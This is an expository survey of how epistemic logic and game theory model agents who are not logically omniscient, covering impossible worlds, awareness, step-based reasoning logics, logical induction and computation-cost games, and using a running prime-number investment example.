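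However, the theorist has to specify the procedure. Halpern and Pucella find lists or awareness sets more suitable if Ann wonders whether the rival has read the report but has no idea what method the rival uses. They also point out that "Ann knows that the number is prime" would mean that she has established it by one particular method. The answer "?" also does not give Ann the probability of 1/2 that makes her stay out.

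### States where arithmetic fails

Another remedy keeps the usual definition of knowledge but changes the states. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, first published in 1975, Hintikka called the assumption of logical omniscience obviously mistaken and proposed that a player's accessible states include some that look possible to her but are not. Veikko Rantala developed formal versions of this idea in 1975 and 1982.

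An *impossible world* is a state with its own list of true sentences, which need not obey the laws of logic. A player knows a sentence if it is true at every state she cannot rule out, whether possible or impossible.

Representing Ann's position now requires two states in which the number has the same digits but is prime in only one. One of these states is impossible, but Ann cannot tell which, so she gives each a probability of 1/2 and stays out. The mathematician's announcement that the number is prime now eliminates the other state, as the father's announcement eliminated states for the muddy children, and Ann becomes certain that the project is good.

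Halpern and Pucella consider this the natural way to describe someone who does not know whether a number is prime. They would make "Ann does not know that the number is prime" true at both states, so that she also knows that she does not know it.

The theorist still has to say which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest that people describe the states by a condition, which may admit impossible ones, rather than listing them one by one. If Ann cares about k numbers, she can start with all 2ᵏ ways of labelling them "prime" or "not prime", of which only one is possible. A simple test removes the obvious errors, such as any state that labels 3 "not prime", but it could not settle a number like 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1. As Ann calculates, she strengthens the test and removes more states.

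Impossible worlds can arise in the same way from a rulebook. Suppose a university's rules allow female students to play a sport but forbid female staff to play it. Someone who lists the possible cases without checking them for consistency will include a woman who is both a student and a staff member, whom the rules both allow and forbid to play.

### When the approaches are equivalent

Suppose a theorist wants Ann to know exactly two sentences, "this number is prime" and "this number is not prime". All three remedies can describe her, and so can awareness sets:

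- With a list or a procedure, the theorist simply includes these two sentences and no others.
- With impossible worlds, Ann's only accessible state is an impossible one where exactly these two sentences are true.
- With awareness, she has no accessible state at all. Every sentence is then trivially true at all her accessible states, so she knows whatever is in her awareness set.

Halpern and Pucella report that this works for any finite set of sentences, whatever the facts are. The set may be empty or contain falsehoods, so no axiom about knowledge, not even the truth principle or the introspection principles, holds in every model of any of these kinds.

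The approaches differ once a player has to consider at least one possible state. With awareness or impossible worlds, everything Ann knows must then be true at that state, so she cannot know both sentences about the number. Lists and procedures still allow her to know both, because they do not use accessible states.

The awareness and impossible-worlds approaches differ on knowledge about knowledge. Suppose Ann knows that she knows that the project is good. With impossible worlds, she must also know that the project is good. The sentence "Ann knows that the project is good" is true at the possible state she considers, and in Halpern and Pucella's models the same states are accessible from everywhere, so the project is good at all of them. With awareness sets, she may not know it, because her set can contain "the project is good" at the state she considers possible and lack it at the true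 state. This difference disappears if the true state must be accessible. The only axiom about knowledge that remains for both approaches is that whatever a player knows is true.

### Adding probabilities

Players in games need probabilities, and a probability distribution requires at least one state. An awareness model assigns probabilities to sets of possible states, as a type space does. Logically equivalent sentences therefore have equal probabilities, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Awareness sets limit what Ann knows, but her probabilities still respect every logical relation between sentences.

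Halpern and Pucella show that these laws fail with impossible worlds. The probabilities of the states still add up to 1, but a sentence and its negation can both be true at a state, or both be untrue. The table gives two sets of beliefs that Ann might hold.

| True at the state | Ann is muddled | Ann is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| only "the number is prime" | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| only "the number is not prime" | 0.15 | 0.15 |
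| both | 0.20 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0.20 |
| **Probability of "prime"** | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| **Probability of "not prime"** | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| **Sum** | 1.20 | 0.80 |

Suppose Bob has promised to invest, so that only the project's quality is in doubt. If Ann is muddled and applies the 2/3 test to "prime", she expects 3 × 0.85 − 2 = 0.55 and invests. If she instead subtracts the probability of "not prime" from 1, she gets 0.65, expects to lose 0.05 and stays out. The two results differ because the formula 3q − 2 is valid only when the probabilities of success and failure add up to 1, and Ann's do not. Her choice now depends on what investing pays at the state where the number is both prime and not prime, which neither logic nor the contract determines. Undecided Ann has the same problem at the state where neither sentence is true.

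Muddled Ann would also pay 0.85 for a ticket that pays 1 if the number is prime and 0.35 for one that pays 1 if it is not. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she is sure to lose 0.20. She sees nothing wrong because she thinks both tickets may pay. A theorist can avoid this by admitting only states where exactly one of the two sentences is true, as in the two-state model of the contract.

Cozic argued in *Impossible states at work* that, of the usual remedies for logical omniscience, impossible states are the best basis for a theory of probability and choice. The probabilities of 1/2 in the two-state model came from the seller's coin, but in other cases a theorist needs some other way to find the probabilities.

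### Impossible worlds derived from choices

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, derives the impossible worlds from a person's choices. In his example, someone can take 100 dollars or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and contains 200 dollars otherwise. If the digit is not 1, a logically omniscient person takes the box. Someone who takes the 100 dollars instead must think the box may be empty, so the theorist needs an impossible world where the digit is 1.

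It may seem simpler to start with a large set of states, including impossible ones, and apply the standard theory of choice. Lipman gives three reasons against this:

- The standard theory assumes preferences over every possible bet. If a person can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, the theorist needs at least 100,000 states, although only one is possible. It would be odd to describe limited reasoners by making them compare far more options.
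- Nothing explains why particular impossible worlds belong in the model, such as one where 200 times 1 is not 200.
- The theory also needs preferences after any piece of news. Nobody has sensible preferences after learning that envelope a contains 10 dollars more than b, b contains 10 dollars more than c, and c contains 10 dollars more than a.

Lipman therefore starts with ordinary options and consistent sets of sentences that someone might be told. For each set, he takes as given the person's preferences after thinking it over. Two sets are logically equivalent if they are true at the same possible states. Under the standard theory, equivalent sets must lead to the same preferences. When they don't, Lipman adds an impossible world at which one set is true and the other is not.

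Suppose the number in the contract is prime and Bob has promised to invest. If Ann is told only the digits, she stays out. If she is told the digits and that the number is prime, she invests. The two sets of sentences are equivalent, because the digits determine whether the number is prime. Modeling her different choices therefore requires a state where the number has these digits but "this number is prime" is not true.

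Lipman then calls one set of sentences more informative to a person than another if adding the second to the first would tell the person nothing new. A set of states matching the equivalences a person recognises exists if and only if this relation meets two conditions. It must be transitive, and one set must be more informative than another exactly when it is more informative than each sentence in the other. If a utility function can also represent the person's preferences given each set of sentences, then under a mild further condition the person behaves as if maximising expected utility over the extended states.

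Lipman's theory requires the relation "more informative than" to be transitive, so it cannot model a person who has a fixed amount of time to reason. Suppose that in an hour Ann can deduce B from A, or C from B, but not C from A. For her, A is then more informative than B, and B more informative than C, but A is not more informative than C. The theory can represent Ann missing the answer to a long calculation, but it cannot explain this by her limited time.

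The extended states are also very flexible, because Lipman does not restrict what the options yield at impossible worlds, and those results decided muddled Ann's choice. He shows that, with the extra states, even someone who recognises every logical equivalence but violates the *sure-thing principle* can be represented as a maximiser of expected utility. That principle implies that results two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. The testable part of the theory therefore lies mainly in the conditions on informativeness. Checking them requires a person's choices after many different pieces of news, and Lipman doubts that anyone can always observe enough of these. A theorist also cannot predict from Ann's choices about one number whether she would recognise another as prime.

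In return, Lipman avoids a common objection to theories of limited reasoning, which is that a person must solve a harder problem than the original one to decide how much to think. His states and probabilities only summarise Ann's choices, so she does not have to calculate with them.

### The collapse objection

If any set of sentences can be an impossible world, the theory explains nothing about what a competent person knows. A theorist therefore wants to exclude worlds with obvious errors and keep those with hidden ones. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, proves that this cannot work if every world is *complete*, meaning that each sentence or its negation is true there.

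He calls an inconsistency *blatant* if a single application of a rule of inference exposes a contradiction. The following sentences seem to contain a better hidden one, because it takes two steps to find:

- The engineer has signed.
- The bank has approved.
- If the engineer has signed, then if the bank has approved, the project goes ahead.
- The project does not go ahead.

A complete state must also settle the sentence "if the bank has approved, the project goes ahead". If it is true, it and the bank's approval imply in one step that the project goes ahead, which contradicts the last sentence. If it is false, that contradicts the engineer's signature and the long conditional, which together imply it in one step. Either way, the state contains a blatant inconsistency.

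The general proof is similar. Suppose a complete state has no blatant inconsistency. Then it never contains both a sentence and its negation, and it treats every "if" sentence as the rules for "if" require. These two facts suffice because "not" and "if" can define "and" and "or". We call a basic sentence true if the state contains it. Induction on sentence length then shows that every sentence in the state is true, so the state is consistent. Every complete impossible world is therefore blatantly impossible. Once a theorist excludes the blatant ones, only possible worlds remain, and Ann is logically omniscient again.

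The two-state model of the contract avoids this result because it treats "this number is prime" as a basic sentence, which no rule for "not" or "if" contradicts. The difficulty returns if the states also describe multiplication. Suppose the number is the product of two 100-digit primes. A complete state where it is prime must contain a mistake in the multiplication of those two primes, at a step that Ann could easily check. Halpern and Pucella notice this problem and get around it by leaving multiplication out of the states.

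Bjerring concludes that the most promising solution is to allow incomplete states, though he does not say how incomplete they may be. Jago (2013) develops this option in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*. A state makes some sentences true and others false, and may leave the rest open. Jago ranks an impossible world by the size of the smallest proof that exposes its contradiction. A state where "p and q" is true and p is false has rank 2. One where "p or q" and "not p" are true and q is false has rank 4. Ann can rule out states of low rank but not those of high rank. The boundary between low and high rank is vague, just as no exact number of sweets makes a party guest greedy.

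If Ann knows "p and q", she rules out every state where p is false, but she may still consider a state that leaves p open, and then she does not know p. Jago treats this failure as vague too. For each sentence that is false at none of her accessible states, her accessibility relation can also be drawn without the impossible worlds where the sentence is not true, and then she knows the sentence. He proves that a player never *determinately* fails to know a trivial consequence of what she determinately knows. Ann's knowledge must stop at some easy step in a long proof, but nobody can say which one.

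This explains why it sounds wrong to say that a rational person has missed a particular easy step. It helps less with games, because a theorist who wants to predict whether Ann invests or stays out needs a definite set of accessible states.

The ranking also measures the length of a proof, not the effort of finding it. If the number is a product of two 100-digit primes, a short proof that it is not prime multiplies them, which takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications. Ann can't find the proof because she doesn't know which numbers to multiply. Jago intends the ranking as a standard of rationality rather than a measure of psychological difficulty, so it need not reflect the effort of finding a proof. Bjerring and Skipper's *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* responds to the collapse differently, with a model that follows a person's reasoning step by step.

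### Types and common knowledge

Halpern and Pucella consider only one person, since they think that adding others raises largely separate issues. This is partly right for types. The construction of the universal type space works for any finite set of states of nature, so a theorist may include both "prime" and "not prime", although one is impossible. Suppose Ann spends an hour on the calculation and Bob does not. Her type can give probability 1 to the number being prime, while his gives it 1/2. The calculation works like a private report and the seller's coin supplies a common prior, so by Aumann's theorem Ann and Bob cannot have common knowledge that their probabilities differ.

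These players still reason perfectly about each other. Every type of Bob can work out Ann's posterior from her type, however long that would take a real person. To describe a Bob who gets her posterior wrong, a theorist would also need impossible descriptions of the players' beliefs. Lipman leaves open the extension to several people, but suggests that the sentences a person learns could include some about what another person knows.

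Lorini (2019), in *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures*, gives each player a list of sentences, which may include sentences about the other players' lists. A player cannot rule out a state if it fits the players' common ground and every sentence on her list is true there. She explicitly believes the sentences on her list and, as before, implicitly believes whatever is true in all the states she cannot rule out.

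The set of all combinations of facts and lists serves as a universal model, which Lorini defines without building up the orders of belief one at a time. This is compatible with Heifetz and Samet's proof that partition models have no universal model, because that proof uses differences in knowledge that no finite sentence can express. *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing* (2023) adapts the model to players whose lists draw on limited vocabularies. But the lists contain no probabilities, and implicit beliefs remain closed under logical consequence. If the common ground excludes states where arithmetic fails, Ann implicitly believes the right answer about the number once its digits are on her list.

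Common knowledge needs a new definition when players can miss the consequences of what they know. One earlier definition relies on an event F that everyone knows whenever it occurs, but such players can know F without knowing a larger event that contains it. Fukuda (2020), in *Formalizing common belief with no underlying assumption on individual beliefs*, therefore requires F to be a *common basis*, meaning that whenever F occurs, every player believes everything that follows from it. An event E is common belief if a common basis occurs and implies that everyone believes E. That everyone believes E then follows from the basis, so everyone believes that too, and the argument repeats at every level. Players may still miss the consequences of anything else they believe.

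An action is *strictly dominated* if some alternative is better whatever the others do. Fukuda shows that players with common belief in rationality, as he defines it, choose only actions that survive the repeated removal of strictly dominated ones. In the earlier game with three columns, Ann therefore still chooses U and Bob still chooses M.

The result does not extend to the prime-number contract. Fukuda describes beliefs about events, and "this number is prime", if true, is the same event as any other truth of arithmetic.

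## Reasoning that takes steps and costs effort

Lists, awareness sets and impossible worlds describe what a player knows at one moment. Suppose Ann has missed one consequence of what she knows that she would see at once if somebody asked her, and another that she could not reach in a lifetime of calculation. These models do not distinguish the two cases, but *dynamic* logics do, because they also represent her reasoning. Ann's knowledge at any moment need not be closed under even one rule of logic, but each inference adds to it and moves it towards closure.

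In the 1990s H. N. Duc added an operator to the logic of knowledge that means "after some reasoning". His players don't immediately see every consequence of what they know, but they can derive any truth of propositional logic if they think for long enough. Rasmussen, who required that players be neither omniscient nor inept, found this too coarse because it treats easy and hard deductions alike. His 2015 logic gives each rule of inference its own operator and specifies how much effort the rule takes.

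### A chain of three steps

Suppose the mathematician has just announced that the number in the contract is prime. Ann now knows three sentences:

- p: the number is prime.
- If p, then q: if the number is prime, the project is good.
- If q, then r: if the project is good, Bob will invest.

She has drawn no conclusions yet. *Modus ponens* is the rule that leads from p and "if p, then q" to q. She uses it once to conclude that the project is good, and again, with that conclusion as a premise, to conclude that Bob will invest. To apply the 2/3 test she needs both facts in one sentence, which takes another rule. The table uses invented costs of 2 for each use of modus ponens and 1 for joining two sentences.

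| Steps | What Ann can newly come to know | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q: the project is good | 2 |
| 2 | r: Bob will invest | 4 |
| 3 | q and r | 5 |

Rasmussen's logic has one axiom for each inference rule. If Ann knows the premises, then after some use of the rule, at its cost, she knows both them and the conclusion. This need not hold for every use, because she could put the same effort into applying modus ponens to other sentences and not reach q. The axioms also assume that she forgets nothing and that the facts stay the same while she thinks.

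Bjerring and Skipper (formerly Rasmussen) model belief instead of knowledge, and they count steps instead of assigning an amount of effort to each rule. Their states include impossible worlds. Ann can come to believe a sentence within n steps if, at every state she cannot rule out, it follows from the sentences true there by at most n uses of the permitted rules. If only the three sentences above are true at one of those states, she can reach q in one step but needs two for r. Steps add up along a chain of reasoning. If she can reach p in one step and "if p, then q" in two, she can reach q in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

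The number of reasoning steps does not depend on the number of states. Suppose Ann considers a thousand states possible and needs a different inference at each one to reach q. Under Bjerring and Skipper's definition, she can still reach q in one step.

Both systems meet the double demand. Knowing the premises never by itself makes Ann know the conclusion, so she isn't omniscient, but she can draw any conclusion that her rules and resources allow. In Rasmussen's logic the second result follows almost immediately, because his axioms state the ability that the demand requires. His logic lacked a description of the states that make its sentences true. Solaki's *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (2017) supplied this description and extended one version of the logic to track how reasoning uses up resources.

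Bjerring and Skipper also use their account against Jago, who held that nobody can definitely miss a trivial consequence of what they know. They imagine a simple machine that believes p₁, "if p₁, then p₂", "if p₂, then p₃" and so on, and can apply modus ponens only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is p₂, and it must miss at least one, so it definitely does not believe p₂. It is still competent, because it can infer p₂ as soon as somebody asks.

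### Who sets the rules and the costs

The theorist has to choose the rules and decide how many steps are trivial or how much each rule costs, and neither system offers a method for doing so. Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave open both the rules and the number of steps that count as trivial. They point out that an experienced logician may see immediately that "if not q, then not p" rules out "p and not q", while a first-year student may not. Rasmussen also leaves the rules and costs unspecified. He gives each rule a single cost, so modus ponens has the same cost for sentences a hundred pages long as for the short ones about the contract.

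Like Jago's ranking of impossible worlds, the operators measure the length of a derivation, not the effort of finding it. If a theorist allowed Ann 10,000 steps, enough to multiply two 100-digit primes, she would count as able to find out that their product is not prime, however hard the derivation was to find. If she is allowed only two or three steps and a few rules, the difference between length and effort hardly matters, because she can try every combination.

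Even if these logics have the right rules and measure effort correctly, they describe only what Ann could work out. To predict her choice, we also need to know what probabilities she holds before she finishes reasoning, and when she stops.

### Probabilities for claims not yet worked out

Under ordinary probability theory, she cannot be unsure whether the number is prime. If it is, she must be as sure of that as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

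In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a "slightly more realistic" theory of personal probability, in which the axioms bind people only as far as they have worked out the logical relations. For example, Ann may give "this number is prime" a probability of 1/2 until she learns that it follows from something she is sure of, and then she must raise it to 1.

Hacking also wanted to weaken the usual argument for the axioms, that anyone who breaks them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose Ann sells for 0.50 a ticket that pays 1 if the number is prime, and it is prime. Her loss was certain from the start, but to exploit her the buyer only had to know a fact of arithmetic that she didn't. By the Dutch book standard, anyone who is not logically omniscient is irrational.

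The weakened axioms constrain Ann's probabilities too little before she has worked something out. If she has never calculated the 87,653rd digit of π, she may assign "it is a 7" a probability of 0.9 as readily as 0.1. Skipper and Bjerring object more generally in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that some attempts to remove logical omniscience from probability theory only replace it with another idealisation, while others give up logical competence altogether. In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci returns to Hacking's idea and proposes norms for how a person's probabilities should change as they reason.

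### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, set a standard for these early probabilities by treating them as prices. Each sentence has a share that is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A reasoner's probability for the sentence on day n is the price at which she will buy or sell the share that day. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic whose proof has at most n characters.

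A *trader* is a program that takes the prices so far and outputs what to buy and sell each day. It is *efficient* if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Some sentences will not yet have been proved or disproved, so Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the sentences already published. A trader *exploits* the prices if its losses under all these assignments stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

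Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most 50 and gains 0.50 a day after that. Ann from the previous section, who priced "prime" at 0.85 and "not prime" at 0.35, would also fail if she kept those prices. A trader could sell her one share of each every day, collecting 1.20 and owing 1 for each pair.

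Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process and describe a program that computes one. Each day the program combines a growing list of traders into a single firm, with a limit on what each may lose, and then finds prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. The firm could exploit any prices that an efficient trader could, so limiting the firm's gains ensures that no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

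Such prices exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 0.50. A trader who bought it below 0.50 and sold it at 0.50 or above would profit at every price. If the trader's orders change gradually from buying to selling, there is a price at which the trader does nothing.

### What holds in the limit and what it costs

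The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the theory refutes. The reasoner therefore becomes logically omniscient only in the limit of infinite time.

A stronger result concerns sequences of sentences. Suppose an efficient program writes out one theorem a day, and the proofs quickly become longer. The price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches 1 as n grows, long before the deductive process reaches the proof. If the seller offered a contract each day on whether a new, longer number is prime, the prices would approach 1 for primes and 0 for other numbers, because an efficient trader can run a primality test. Where no efficient method finds a pattern, the prices approach the observed frequencies.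 If the distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10.

None of this constrains the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, because finitely many days of bad prices do not allow unlimited profit. On the day Ann reads her contract, a logical inductor could therefore assign probability 0.99 to the claim that the number in it is prime, whether or not it is.

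There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every level below 1, such as 0.99, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. To find out whether a sentence was provable, we could search for a proof and, at the same time, for a level that the price failed to exceed after the day computed for it. One search would always succeed, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1. We could then decide whether any given sentence of arithmetic was provable, which logicians have shown no program can do.

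Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It has to track more traders each day, and making it run faster slows its convergence. It also does not select which calculations to do, so Ann would receive a price for every sentence it had reached, but no advice on whether another hour of calculation about this number was worthwhile.

### Games in which players pay for computation

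Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, include that decision in the game. Each player chooses a machine, a computer program that takes the player's type as input and outputs an action. A player's payoff depends on everyone's types and actions and on the machines' *complexity*, which may represent running time, memory, program length or the trouble of switching to a new machine. An equilibrium is a set of machines, one for each player, such that no player gains by being the only one to switch machines.

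In their opening example, a single player sees a random odd number and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and giving up pays $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer, however long the number is.

Halpern and Pass then take odd numbers between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹. A machine that stops almost at once is free, any slower one costs $2, and every primality test is slow. About one odd number in 35 of this size is prime, which gives the following expected payoffs:

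| Machine | Expected payoff in dollars |
|---|---|
| Test the number and answer correctly | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Always answer "not prime" | about −27 |
| Always give up | 1 |

The equilibrium is to give up without computing anything. The player has to compare machines before seeing the number. If the number is prime, the best machine for it is one that prints "prime" immediately, but nobody could pick that machine without already knowing the answer. In an ordinary Bayesian game, by contrast, a strategy that is best on average is also best for every type with positive probability.

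We can add a cost to the prime-number contract in the same way, by letting Ann and Bob each test the number privately at a cost of c. If both test it and invest when it is prime, each expects 1/2 − c, since the number is prime half the time. Investing without a test loses 1/2 on average even if the other player is certain to invest. If c is above 1/2, neither tests and both stay out. If c is below 1/2, both testing is an equilibrium, but so is both staying out without testing, because if Bob is going to stay out, the answer is worthless to Ann and even a cost of a millionth would be wasted.

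### Games without an equilibrium

A game may have no equilibrium if computation reduces players' payoffs. Halpern and Pass show this with rock-paper-scissors. A win adds 1 to a player's payoff and a loss subtracts 1. Using a machine that always makes the same choice subtracts 1, and using one that randomises subtracts 2. A player who randomises could do at least as well in the game itself by always making the choice that does best against the other machine, and she would lose 1 less for computation. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both machines make fixed choices, at least one player can gain by switching to another choice, so there is no equilibrium.

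The same happens if the first 10,000 steps are free. A machine that tosses fair coins for a limited time cannot choose rock with a probability of exactly 1/3, because every probability it can produce is a whole number divided by a power of 2. It can come very close, so the players can reach a state where nobody gains more than a tiny amount by switching. A computable game with finitely many types has an exact equilibrium if randomising is free and the players mix over a finite set of machines.

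### What the costs explain

Assuming that reasoning takes a modest amount of effort can explain behaviour that standard theory rules out. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the players know how many rounds they will play, the only standard equilibrium is for both to defect in every round, but in experiments people often cooperate.

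Halpern and Pass consider the strategy *tit for tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the final round and then defect, which requires counting the rounds. If using memory lowers a player's payoff at all, and later payoffs count for somewhat less than earlier ones, then in a long enough game the gain from that last defection is smaller than the loss from keeping count. Both players can therefore play tit for tat in equilibrium. Halpern and Pass suggest testing this by showing players a counter and seeing whether they cooperate less.

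Without such tests, a theorist can use costs to explain too much. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that any computable set of strategies can be made an equilibrium by setting the costs of all the others high enough. They reply that people do keep to strategies they know to be imperfect because changing is a nuisance. Rasmussen's costs faced the same objection, and the answer again depends on measuring the costs independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain.

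The model also assumes that players know how long each machine runs and how often it is right, and that they choose the best one without effort. Halpern and Pass think this is reasonable for players with long experience of the game. For others, choosing a machine may be harder than the original problem. Lipman avoided this difficulty by inferring his probabilities from a person's choices. Halpern and Pass suggest giving players a few machines they understand, including one, "think further", that may produce more machines.

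### Costs and beliefs about beliefs

Part of the theory of types carries over to these games. The players in a machine game have types and a common prior, and a type can include the player's own cost of computing. In the contract, suppose Ann gives probability r to Bob testing the number and investing if it is prime. Testing is worth its cost c to her if (3r − 2)/2 is at least c. With c = 0.1, she needs r to be at least about 0.73, instead of 2/3 when c = 0. Her r depends on what she thinks Bob's cost is and on what she thinks he believes about hers, so the whole hierarchy of beliefs matters again, and an ordinary type space can represent it.

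But the players still form their hierarchy of beliefs at no computational cost. Ann incurs a cost for testing the number but none for working out what Bob thinks she thinks his costs are, although the second calculation may be harder for a real person. Halpern and Pass proposed attaching costs to beliefs as well as actions, and to the reasoning that makes an action rationalizable. They expected it to be fairly easy to model players' beliefs about each other's costs. They left open whether such models could yield results like Aumann and Brandenburger's on what players must know to reach an equilibrium.

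*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) uses multi-agent influence diagrams, which are graphs of the decisions, chance events and payoffs in a game. Players may have different beliefs about the game and about each other's beliefs, to infinite depth or, for more realistic players, to a finite depth. As in Kets's type spaces, a finite depth is fixed in advance. If each further level took effort, players would instead choose their depth, and Ann would think one level further only when the answer might change whether she invests.
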